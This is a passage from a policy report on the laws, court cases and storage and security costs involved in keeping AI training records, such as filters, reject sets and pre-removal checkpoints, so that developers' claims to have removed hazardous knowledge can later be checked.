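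The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents. To check a claim that data was removed from the training set, the auditor could need the filter version, the corpus and the checkpoints, but the act doesn't require the developer to keep them. If a developer filters a model's data in February 2027 and replaces the filter that August, the first auditor may find only the replacement. Missing materials should be less of a problem in later audits, because the audits are annual and a developer is less likely to have deleted the materials for a recent model.

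The developer can prevent the auditor from taking notes, or from copying, keeping or removing materials, to protect trade secrets or security. This is understandable when the material includes a model with weapons knowledge. But the auditor may then have no files of its own to consult if someone questions the audit years later. The auditor's signed report would remain, and it must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed.

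The developer must keep an unredacted copy of this audit report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. Because the audit covers the whole company, it is unclear from the wording whether the five years start when the developer withdraws its last frontier model or when it withdraws the models it offered at the time of the audit. The developer must also publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

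An audit report could be much better evidence than the developer's own description. If an auditor reran a filter in 2028 and recorded the result, an investigator in 2033 would have an outsider's dated account of the test, even if the filter no longer existed. The report could also include hashes of the files the auditor saw, though the act neither requires nor forbids this.

### Training data in California

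California AB 2013 covers far more developers than the frontier laws do. It applies to generative AI systems that the public in California can use, if developers released or substantially modified them after the start of 2022. According to the law firm Goodwin, developers must post details of their datasets on their websites, including the sources, the number of data points, the collection dates, and any cleaning or processing and its purpose. A developer that filtered out documents about pathogens should therefore disclose that it did so and why.

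The law requires developers only to describe their data, not to keep the datasets, the removed documents or the code. It can still lead a careful company to keep better records, because data is hard to describe accurately after the fact. The law took effect in January 2026 and applied to systems up to four years old. Goodwin warns that developers may struggle to document data from many sources, some of unclear origin, and advises them to set up audit trails and registries of datasets.

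California's employment rules go further by covering data itself. The rules, announced in the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover software that makes employment decisions or helps people make them, for example by screening résumés. Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) reports that they raised the retention period for employment records from two years to four and extended it to "automated-decision system data". The period starts when the employer creates the record or takes the personnel action, whichever is later, according to California Employers Association's *AI and Employee Data* (2026).

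This data includes the system's inputs and outputs, and data used to develop or customize it "for use by a particular employer". Suppose a chain of stores pays a software company to adapt a language model for screening résumés, and the company trains it on 50,000 of the chain's past applications. The chain would have to keep those applications, but the rule would not cover the trillions of words the language model originally learned from.

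Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025) report in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that an earlier draft would have required anyone who sold or provided an AI system covered by the regulations to keep all data used to train the underlying model. The final rules are narrower and place the retention duty on employers and others the regulations cover. Waddell and colleagues, who write for a law firm that represents employers, welcome the narrower rule as less burdensome. An employer would almost never have a copy of a language model's training corpus to keep, and the software company might not have one either if it had started from another developer's model.

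For the data the rule covers, an auditor checking unlearning with Gulati and Wunder's method would have the tuning records. But the rule doesn't mention models, so the employer or its supplier could probably delete the checkpoints that the method also requires.

### A presumption against developers without records

Some copyright bills would instead give authors and artists a way to find out whether a developer had trained a model on their work, and one would penalize a developer that failed to answer.

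California's AB 412 would require developers to document the covered material they used for training and to provide a way for copyright holders to ask about their own works, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026). A committee held the bill on August 13, 2026, according to the California Legislature's status page, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026). In California, this usually ends a bill's chances for the session, which closed at the end of that month.

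The federal TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in 2025, would let copyright holders obtain a subpoena from a federal court clerk if they believed in good faith that a developer had used their work. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works or records sufficient to identify them with certainty. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

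Such a presumption can encourage developers to keep records, though it doesn't specify which ones. To prove that it had not used a novel, a developer would need a complete record of its training corpus. An inclusion proof would not be enough, because it can't show that a document was absent.

The presumption gives a developer that did use the novel less reason to keep its records. The records would prove the copying, and if the developer deleted them, the court would only presume the same thing. Deletion might even let the developer dispute the copying. Deterring such a developer requires a separate penalty for destroying evidence, which courts can already impose in some circumstances. The presumption would also establish only that the developer copied the work, so the developer could still argue that the copying was legal.

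Lawmakers could apply the same idea to removal claims. If a developer said it had filtered out weapons knowledge but couldn't produce the filter version, the logs and the data, a regulator would presume that it had not. The developer makes the claim and controls the evidence, so asking it for proof is reasonable. But unlike the use of a copyrighted work, a removal claim is voluntary under most of these laws, so some developers might keep good records and others might stop making specific claims.

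### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Three newer federal proposals for the most capable models would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

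These proposals could make removal claims easier to check at release. A developer that has just used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model probably still has the earlier checkpoint, and an evaluator inside the company might even watch the filter run. Such access would help with a check several years later only if the evaluators kept copies or the law also required the developer to keep them.

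The White House has relied on voluntary commitments so far. In an accord signed with President Trump in September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards would be a natural place to specify which artefacts a company should keep for its auditors.

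### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets a retention duty for companies that provide "high-impact" AI, a category based on use that includes systems for medical care, hiring and loans. Under Article 34, they must prepare and keep documents that show what they did to make these systems safe and reliable. They must also be able to explain the systems' results, with an overview of the training data where this is technically feasible.

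For the largest models, Article 32 instead requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks and to report the results to the government. A removal claim about a general-purpose language model would fit more naturally under this article, but the act includes no similar duty to keep documents there. The act also allows the government to demand materials and inspect a company when it suspects a violation.

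China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require companies to use training data from lawful sources. Under Article 19, a company being inspected must explain the source, size and type of its training data and provide the necessary technical and data support. An inspector could presumably ask to see the training data. The measures don't specify how long a company must keep the data.

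*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires reviewers to read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, at least 96% of which must be acceptable. They must also check at least 10% of the data with keywords or classifiers, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. Companies that collect their own data must have records of the collection. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

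A company needs the corpus to carry out these tests, so the corpus must exist at the time of the assessment, but the document doesn't set a period for keeping it afterwards. The tests are also too loose to support a claim that certain content was removed. A sample of 4,000 items can pass with 160 unacceptable ones, and the same share of a corpus of 10 billion items would be 400 million. The document mainly covers political, discriminatory and otherwise illegal content, which is much more common than detailed instructions for making a weapon.

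China sets a minimum retention period for one kind of log. Under rules in force since September 2025, companies normally have to label AI-generated content. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the company can provide it but must keep a log of the transaction for at least six months. An investigator could use the log to find out who received the content, but not how the company filtered its training data.

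## What happens when courts and regulators order AI data kept or destroyed?

Most AI laws would let a developer delete its training corpus or an old checkpoint soon after releasing a model. But anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit in a US court has to keep the evidence. In several copyright cases, courts have made OpenAI and Anthropic keep data or open it to the other side. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy data and the models they built with it. These cases involved the same kinds of artefacts that an investigator would need to check a removal claim, although they weren't about weapons knowledge.

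### The duty to preserve evidence

The duty to preserve evidence comes from common law (earlier court decisions) and covers material relevant to the expected dispute. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court can do when a party loses electronic evidence. According to Grimm (2015), the court must first find that the party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit it faced or expected, that the party failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that nobody can restore or replace the information through discovery, in which the parties obtain evidence from each other.

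The penalty then depends on harm and intent. Under the rule, which e-Discovery Team reproduces with the drafting committee's notes, a court that finds the loss harmed the other side can order only measures to repair the harm. It can go further if it finds that the party that lost the information meant to deprive the other side of it and was not merely careless. The court can then presume that the information was unfavorable to that party, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

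Suppose a developer replaces its filter for hazardous biology in March 2027 and deletes the old version in a routine cleanup. In 2030 a customer sues, alleging that the developer's claim about what it removed was false. If the developer had no reason in 2027 to expect a lawsuit, it had no duty to keep the filter. Rule 37(e) also gives the customer no remedy, because it doesn't cover information lost before the duty began, according to the committee note quoted in Ward and Smith's *Spoiler Alert*. If the customer's lawyer had threatened in February 2027 to sue over the filter, the same cleanup could have led to penalties.

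A separate retention duty would help the customer. Under the committee's notes, a court may consider whether another law required a party to keep the lost information, but breaking such a law doesn't by itself prove that the party failed to preserve evidence for the lawsuit.

### ChatGPT's deleted conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organizations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced their work. In January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting any logs.

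Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused at first to issue a preservation order. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws gave them the right to it. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would keep these conversations without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated May 13, directed it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion. The order applied only from then on.

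OpenAI appealed the order and called it an "overreach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats* reports that several ChatGPT users tried to join the case to protect their conversations, but the court refused because they weren't parties to it. In August the judge approved a plan for OpenAI to sample the preserved conversations, after which the two sides would discuss the order's future (MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025)).

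The two sides then agreed to end the order, and the judge approved the agreement on October 9, 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI could resume deleting conversations from September 26 onward. It still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and keep saving the output of certain accounts. The order therefore covered about four and a half months of deleted conversations.

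Such logs could help an investigator find out whether users had obtained hazardous knowledge from a model that supposedly lacked it, but they would not show which documents a filter removed. The order to "segregate" the logs is also a useful precedent, because a court could require a developer to keep a pre-removal checkpoint in the same way, apart from its ordinary systems and only for the case.

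### Two deleted book datasets

The authors suing OpenAI had a harder problem, because OpenAI had deleted some of the training data itself. The two datasets, Books1 and Books2, held ebooks from Library Genesis (LibGen), an online collection of pirated books. According to LegalReader, OpenAI deleted them in 2022, a year before it faced any copyright lawsuit of this kind, and says it has never deleted any other training datasets.

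*OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets* (Hershberger, 2025) reports that OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because of "non-use". It later withdrew this explanation and argued that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered all of its reasons. Those reasons could greatly affect damages, since US copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, compared with a usual minimum of $750. Messages in which employees discussed deleting the books because they were pirated might help prove that OpenAI knew it was breaking the law.

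In November 2025, Judge Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up the privilege, in part by denying that it had infringed willfully. She ordered it to hand over its written communications with in-house lawyers about the reasons for the deletion, and internal references to LibGen that it had withheld, according to the New York Daily News (2025). But she rejected the authors' argument that the messages had lost protection because they furthered a crime or fraud (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025)).

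OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. At a hearing in January 2026, he said the privilege might apply, but that OpenAI's changes of position were "not a good look" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026)). On February 6 he reversed Wang's ruling, finding that OpenAI had neither disclosed any privileged material nor changed its position on whether the legal advice was privileged (MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026)). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein reverses Magistrate Judge’s ruling on OpenAI’s attorney-client privilege* (2026) calls the decision completely correct.

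OpenAI paid legal fees and received embarrassing publicity over the dispute, but after the February ruling the authors had neither the datasets nor the lawyers' messages about them. To get a penalty under Rule 37(e), they would have to show that OpenAI already expected a lawsuit in 2022, and the best evidence of that might be in those messages.

A removal claim could face the same difficulty. If a developer deletes its reject set on a lawyer's advice, an investigator may never learn whether it did so to save storage or to hide a faulty filter. A dated deletion log with a short business reason would help if the developer wrote it as an ordinary company record rather than as a request for legal advice. The presumption in the proposed TRAIN Act would not depend on why a developer deleted its records.

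### Inspecting training data

Where the training data still exists, courts and parties have arranged for outsiders to examine it. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed to inspect its data in a secure room at its San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. Reviewers couldn't bring in recording devices.

The news organizations searched the data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up for them. In a letter to the court in November 2024, their lawyers wrote that OpenAI engineers had erased the programs and search results on one of these machines. The lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching by then. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure and file names, so the recovered files couldn't be used to trace where the articles had gone. The lawyers didn't allege that OpenAI had erased the material on purpose, and OpenAI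 blamed a configuration change that the news organizations had requested. An auditor who searches a corpus for hazardous documents on the developer's machines would face the same risk, and should have the right to keep a protected copy of the search programs and results.

Anthropic negotiated a similar arrangement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors filed in August 2024. The parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) lists a "Protocol for Inspection of Training Data and Source Code" among three agreed sets of rules for discovery. Anthropic also produced more than 80,000 documents, and the parties took 20 depositions. A private lawsuit can therefore give outsiders far more detailed access than the AI Office sought in its first requests for information. But that access covers only what the dispute requires, and courts often keep the results confidential.

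A court can also order a developer to hand over copies of its data. In a separate case that music publishers brought against Anthropic, a magistrate judge ordered the company on September 8, 2025 to give them the text and metadata of two datasets of pirated books (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026)). For a reject set full of weapons-related papers, inspection on the developer's premises would be safer than handing over copies, since every additional copy would need protection.

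### The files Anthropic agreed to destroy

The datasets in the music publishers' case came from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), and were also central to *Bartz*. In June 2025 the court held that training language models on books was fair use, and so was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. It did not extend this ruling to the pirated copies, which the plaintiffs said Anthropic had downloaded to build a central library. The parties announced a $1.5 billion settlement that August.

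Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic still had its datasets, so the lawyers could compile a list of 482,460 books covered by the settlement, which works out at a little over $3,000 per book. The surviving files helped the authors prove which books Anthropic had copied. This is a problem for anyone who wants developers to keep records, because a developer that expects its records to expose it to a claim of this size has a reason to delete them while it still legally can.

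The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic, within 30 days of the final judgment, to destroy the original files from both collections and all copies made from them. Anthropic must then certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers. It can keep its scans of print books. In IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, called the destruction "hugely important", in part because it would prevent Anthropic from using the datasets again by mistake.

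The agreement also includes a statement resembling a removal claim, in which Anthropic "represents" that no part of either dataset was in the training corpus of any language model it has released commercially. The authors' lawyers had inspected training data before the settlement, but the statement was not tested at trial.

Checking later whether a commercial model was trained on the pirated files would require the training corpora, which the agreement doesn't require Anthropic to keep, and probably the files themselves. If an investigator found a novel in a commercial model's corpus, Anthropic could reply that the text came from a print copy it had bought and scanned. Comparing the text with the pirated file might settle the question, because different copies of a book have different scanning errors, page headers and missing passages. Once Anthropic has destroyed the file, the comparison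 is impossible, and hashes would help only if someone had made them from the same extracted text that went into the corpus.

A more detailed version of the claim has since appeared in a lawsuit by Daniel Gilbert, an author who left the settlement to sue on his own and alleges that Anthropic copied his book. In its answer, filed on August 19, 2026, Anthropic admits that it downloaded books from LibGen in 2021 and PiLiMi in 2022, and that the collections included at least part of his book. It also says it halted a training run in 2022 to remove books from both sources (PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026)). To check this account, Gilbert's experts would want the logs of the halted run, its last checkpoint, and the training corpora from before and after the removal. If Anthropic had deleted any of these in the ordinary course of business in 2022, two years before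 *Bartz*, Gilbert would probably have no remedy under Rule 37(e).

The court granted final approval and entered judgment in *Bartz* on July 20, 2026, which set the deadline for destroying the files at August 19, the day Anthropic answered Gilbert. But the settlement agreement doesn't require Anthropic to do anything inconsistent with its "existing legal preservation obligation" or with a court order in the United States or abroad. Anthropic can therefore keep files past the deadline if it must preserve them for the music publishers, for Gilbert or for other authors who left the settlement.

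How much Anthropic has to keep is less clear. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), authors and publishers validly withdrew 1,802 books from the settlement. Files for those books might be enough to prove that Anthropic copied them. But an expert checking whether Anthropic had removed both collections from a training run would need a full inventory of them, and preferably the files too. The word "existing" could also cause a dispute over whether the exception covers lawsuits that began after the agreement. Anthropic might still have a duty to preserve evidence in those lawsuits, regardless of the settlement.

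One author asked for Anthropic to delete its AI models, but the judge rejected the request because it went beyond the settlement. By late November 2026 the administrator was preparing the first payments, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The agreement does not require Anthropic to file its certificate of destruction with the court, so the public may not learn when the company destroyed the last copies.

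### Orders to delete models

The FTC has gone further than the *Bartz* settlement and required companies to delete the models themselves, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The reasoning, according to EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, is that a company shouldn't keep profiting from a model it built with data it had no right to use. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel trace the remedy to a 2019 order that required Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy algorithms it had derived from people's data without proper notice and consent.

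A later settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, set a pattern by requiring the company to delete, within 90 days, any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with improperly obtained user data. According to Mintz (2024), the company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so. Two months later the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over an app that collected children's personal information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that the companies had to swear under penalty of perjury that they had destroyed the data and any models built with it.

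In 2023 the FTC obtained similar terms from Edmodo, an education company, and from Amazon over videos from its Ring security cameras. That December it obtained them from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, after objecting to how the company had used facial recognition in its stores. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* treats the Rite Aid case as an expansion of the remedy, and distinguishes deletion orders based on a company's data from those based on how it used a model.

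To comply with such an order, a company has to know which models it trained on the forbidden data. Without good logs, it may have to guess or delete more than necessary. The company could destroy the models and still keep a list of their names, hashes and training datasets, unless the order also covered those records. An investigator who later found a suspicious model on the company's servers could compare its hash with the list, though this would catch only exact copies.

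Deletion is also hard for an outsider to confirm, because an investigator would have to search every server and backup to be sure that no copy survived. The Everalbum and WW settlements relied instead on the company's own report or sworn statement, which carries a penalty if it is false.

Obeying a deletion order could also destroy irreplaceable evidence of whether a developer removed data from a model as it claimed. Suppose a developer trains a model on illegally obtained patient records, then uses unlearning to remove them. An order in the FTC's usual terms would cover the pre-removal checkpoint and probably the public model too, because the developer used the records to build both. If patients sued over what the public model had revealed, their experts would need both files. Before deleting anything, the developer could ask the court and the FTC to let an outside custodian hold one sealed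 copy of each until the lawsuit ended.

### The order on Grok

In January 2026, the European Commission ordered the social network X to keep all internal documents and data relating to the chatbot Grok until the end of the year. The order came after users had shared sexualized images of women and children made with Grok. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as a preventive measure and notes that no investigation of Grok had begun.

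The Commission issued the order under the Digital Services Act, which gives it supervisory powers over very large online platforms, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. The Commission was already investigating X on other matters. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports that the order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* dates the earlier order to January 2025.

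The Commission could argue that the broad phrase "documents and data" covers a filter, a training dataset or a checkpoint in X's possession. A similar order would be useful when someone first questions a removal claim, because it could stop deletion while officials decide what to examine. However, the Digital Services Act's rules for very large platforms wouldn't cover a company that publishes a model's weights without running an online platform. Against such a company, the Commission would have to rely on the AI Act, whose enforcement rules don't expressly provide for preservation orders.

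The Grok order expires on December 31, 2026 unless the Commission extends it again. After that, X could delete the records unless another order, law or expected lawsuit required it to keep them.

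## What does it cost to store the records and keep them secure?

A developer could store the training text, the filter and 100 checkpoints of a large open-weight model for ten years for about $100,000, so saving money is a poor reason to delete most of the records behind a removal claim. But some of these records are dangerous, and protecting them could cost millions because it requires vetted staff and an isolated room.

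### The storage bill

AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists Deep Archive, the cheapest storage from Amazon's cloud business, at $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, or about $1 per terabyte. AWS aims it at customers such as banks and hospitals that keep records for seven to ten years or longer. At that price, storing a terabyte for ten years costs about $120.

Reflection AI's Beam, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of training text. At two bytes each, its weights take up 1.0 terabyte. A full checkpoint also includes the optimizer state. With Adam, a standard optimizer, a common setup adds a more precise four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte running averages, which brings the checkpoint to 14 bytes per parameter, or 7.0 terabytes. A token of English text averages about four characters of one byte each, so the training corpus is about 95 terabytes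 before compression.

The table applies the AWS price to Beam as if its developer had also filtered the data and used unlearning. The sizes of the filter, the reject set and the transcripts are assumptions.

| Record | Size | Cost for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Filter version (code, word list and a small classifier) | 1 GB | $0.12 |
| Pre-removal checkpoint, weights only | 1 TB | $120 |
| Transcripts of 100 million reinforcement-learning attempts, at 20,000 tokens each | 8 TB | $1,000 |
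| Reject set, if the filter removed the same share as the strict *Deep Ignorance* filter | 9 TB | $1,100 |
| Training corpus | 95 TB | $11,400 |
| 100 checkpoints with optimizer state | 702 TB | $84,200 |
| Total | 815 TB | $97,800 |

Most of the bill is for the 100 full checkpoints, which an auditor needs only for rerunning parts of the training. To compare the model before and after unlearning, an auditor needs two sets of weights, which cost $240 to store for ten years.

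Keeping the raw material can raise the total considerably. Web pages contain a lot of code and formatting besides their text, and original pages that filled 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) would cost $1.2 million to store. A billion images at 200 kilobytes each would cost $24,000, and 100 million hours of video at a gigabyte per hour would cost $12 million. For a claim about text, the developer can usually do without the original pages, because the training corpus and the reject set together contain the text that went into the filter, provided the developer saved both before mixing the sources.

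RAND (2024), a research organization, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Storing everything in the table for ten years would cost about an eighth of 1% of the GPT-4 figure. The largest newer models probably cost more to train, so storage would be an even smaller share.

### Fees and rising prices

A developer can still run up a large bill by storing each document as a separate file. AWS charges for 40 kilobytes of extra metadata on every file in Deep Archive, 8 of them at the much higher price of standard storage, according to its pricing page, *Amazon S3*. For a corpus of 10 billion documents, the metadata would cost about $260,000 over ten years, more than 20 times as much as storing the text. Packing the documents into large files avoids this cost.

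Retrieving records costs another $0.02 per gigabyte, as much as 20 months of storage, according to Rojas (2026) in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month*. For Beam's corpus that would be $1,900. AWS also charges its standard storage rate for the temporary copy that the customer reads, or about $2,200 for a month. An auditor who wanted the corpus on computers outside AWS would pay up to $8,600 more, at the $0.09 per gigabyte AWS uses in its examples, but working on AWS machines in the same region avoids that charge. Retrieval takes 12 to 48 hours, which is fast enough for an audit.

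A slower bulk option costs an eighth as much. A developer could use it to read back all 815 terabytes once a year and compare their hashes with the original hashes for about $2,000 a year, plus the charge for temporary copies.

Hard drives have become more expensive and harder to get for anyone who wants to buy them instead of renting space. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* reported in August 2026 that the price of a 30-terabyte hard drive had risen from $495 to $1,216 in a year, according to a company that sells storage systems. The manufacturers Seagate and Western Digital had told investors that their large drives were sold out through 2027. In the autumn, the storage company NetApp raised its prices for hard-drive systems by up to 40% (Kovar, 2026, *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*).

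Huxiu's Chinese industry analysis, *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026), found that the average price per gigabyte rose much less, by 14% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The difference is probably due to large customers having long-term contracts. According to the analysis, demand for large drives is growing by 40% to 50% a year and supply by only 30% to 35%, and a big increase in supply is unlikely before 2028.

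At the August price, the 28 drives needed for Beam's records would cost about $34,000. Keeping two copies and replacing every drive once in ten years would cost $136,000, not counting power and space. In late November, Rojas still gave the old price for Deep Archive. Even if AWS tripled that price, storing the records there for ten years would cost less than $300,000.

### Projects that keep their records

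Several open projects already keep and publish most of these records. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models from Switzerland, states that anyone can download all the training datasets in reproducible versions. The project also publishes major intermediate checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters and checkpoints from every major stage of training, including reinforcement learning. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint is 32 gigabytes and would cost about $4 to store for ten years.

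*SwaFlow* (2026) goes further by releasing 386 resumable training states, the order of the data, and code that regenerates the text behind any step, so researchers can rerun parts of the training. Its team saved a state every 20 billion tokens but didn't release all of them. Gensyn's Open-1B, the small model that anyone can check step by step, comes with about 810 checkpoints. If each includes the optimizer state, at 14 bytes per parameter, they take up about 18 terabytes, which would cost about $2,200 to store for ten years.

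Other researchers use such collections. Choi and colleagues could use the Pythia models to test their methods for checking training data because EleutherAI had published the models' checkpoints and data order.

Commercial developers rarely publish their training code or enough information to reproduce their training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 model releases. All 14 that it classed as open-source provided both, and none of the 27 that published only their weights provided either. Some of the companies behind those 27 may have kept the records privately.

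These projects show that keeping the records is affordable and technically feasible, but they have an easier job than a developer with a removal claim. Most of their models are smaller, and they don't need to keep their files secret. Publishing files also doesn't oblige a project to retain them, since it can take them down.

### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists (Häggström's *On model weight preservation*). Anthropic called this a "small and low-cost first step", which fits the arithmetic above. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on January 5, 2026 (Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

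The promise would be of limited use for checking a removal claim. If Anthropic applied unlearning to a model before releasing it, the promise would cover the released version, but it would cover the checkpoint from before the unlearning only if employees had made significant use of it. The promise also doesn't mention training data or filters, and it doesn't give outsiders a right to see the weights.

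Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights could also end with the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the promise in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggested that Anthropic also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it ceased to exist. Without such an arrangement, a developer's bankruptcy might leave nobody able to check its removal claim.

### Keeping old files usable

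A stored checkpoint is useless if nobody can run it. Anthropic retires old models because keeping them available to the public is costly and complex, even though storing the weights is cheap. An audit, by contrast, needs the model for only a few weeks. If a suitable server rents for $50 an hour, a week of testing around the clock costs $8,400.

The software needs more care than the hardware. The developer should save the exact code, the settings, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and every library the code depends on, all of which take up little space. The developer should also have someone load the model and run a few test questions every year, since a missing file is much easier to replace after one year than after nine. If this work took an engineer two weeks a year at a salary cost of $300,000, it would add about $115,000 over ten years, more than the whole storage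 bill.

These steps are enough to ask a model questions on newer hardware. Repeating its training bit for bit generally requires the same type of processor, unless the developer used a method such as Gensyn's. Keeping an old GPU server working for a decade could easily cost several hundred thousand dollars, so a developer would need a strong reason to do it.

### Why some records are dangerous

A pre-removal checkpoint is a working model that still has the knowledge its developer decided to remove. RAND explains that reproducing a model's weights takes data, algorithms and a lot of computing power, but someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. A version trained on unfiltered data is equally dangerous, and both are more dangerous than the released model in the area where the developer saw a risk.

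A reject set is less immediately useful because someone still has to turn the text into a working skill or a trained model. But the filter has already searched billions of documents and collected those most likely to be hazardous. Many will be harmless, as were many of those flagged by the *Deep Ignorance* word list. A classifier's scores would help a reader find the worst ones, so a developer should store the scores separately from the text.

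The filter contains little hazardous information, but someone could use it to find hazardous documents in any other collection. It is probably the least dangerous of these records, because researchers have published methods for building similar filters. The training corpus and the logs need ordinary business security. If the filter worked, the corpus contains little hazardous material.

### What protection costs

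RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and malicious insiders, and Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups. Level 5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve it. At that level, weights that aren't in commercial use stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Such isolation is easier for a stored checkpoint than for a commercial model, which has to be online to serve customers.

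*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out more detailed draft requirements for Level 5, including specially built facilities, several grades of staff vetting, and approval by two people for critical operations. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. A checkpoint stored in 2026 would therefore probably have weaker protection for its first few years.

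The think tank IFP estimates that full-scale Level 5 data centers for running AI models would cost tens of billions of dollars. An archive needs much less equipment. Beam's records fit on 28 drives, and a single server with eight 192-gigabyte GPUs could hold Beam's weights for testing.

Most of the cost would be for staff. As a rough illustration, suppose a secure room costs $2 million to build and equip. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, and two more could manage the records. At $200,000 a year each, the seven would cost $14 million over ten years. The total of $16 million is more than 160 times the storage bill and about a fifth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

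The same room could hold records for 20 models, which would reduce the cost to $800,000 per model. A developer that already protects its newest models to this standard could add a few drives to its existing facility for much less. A small developer with one model and no secure facility would find the expense hardest to bear.

Security also conflicts with ordinary backup practice. AWS keeps data in several separate places so that one accident can't destroy it, but RAND warns that a single less secure copy can undo the protection of all the others. A developer can safely keep many copies of the logs and the filtered corpus, but should probably keep no more than two copies of a pre-removal checkpoint, both equally well guarded.

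### Technical safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to encrypt the checkpoint and store it on drives with no network connection. A thief would then need both a drive and the key. The main drawback is that the key could be lost during the ten years of storage, which would have the same effect as deleting the file.

Splitting the key reduces both risks. In a method called secret sharing, the developer divides the key among several holders so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, and any smaller group learns nothing. When two of three holders are enough, the method works like drawing a line on a graph:

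1. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x.
2. The three holders each receive one point on the line: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19).
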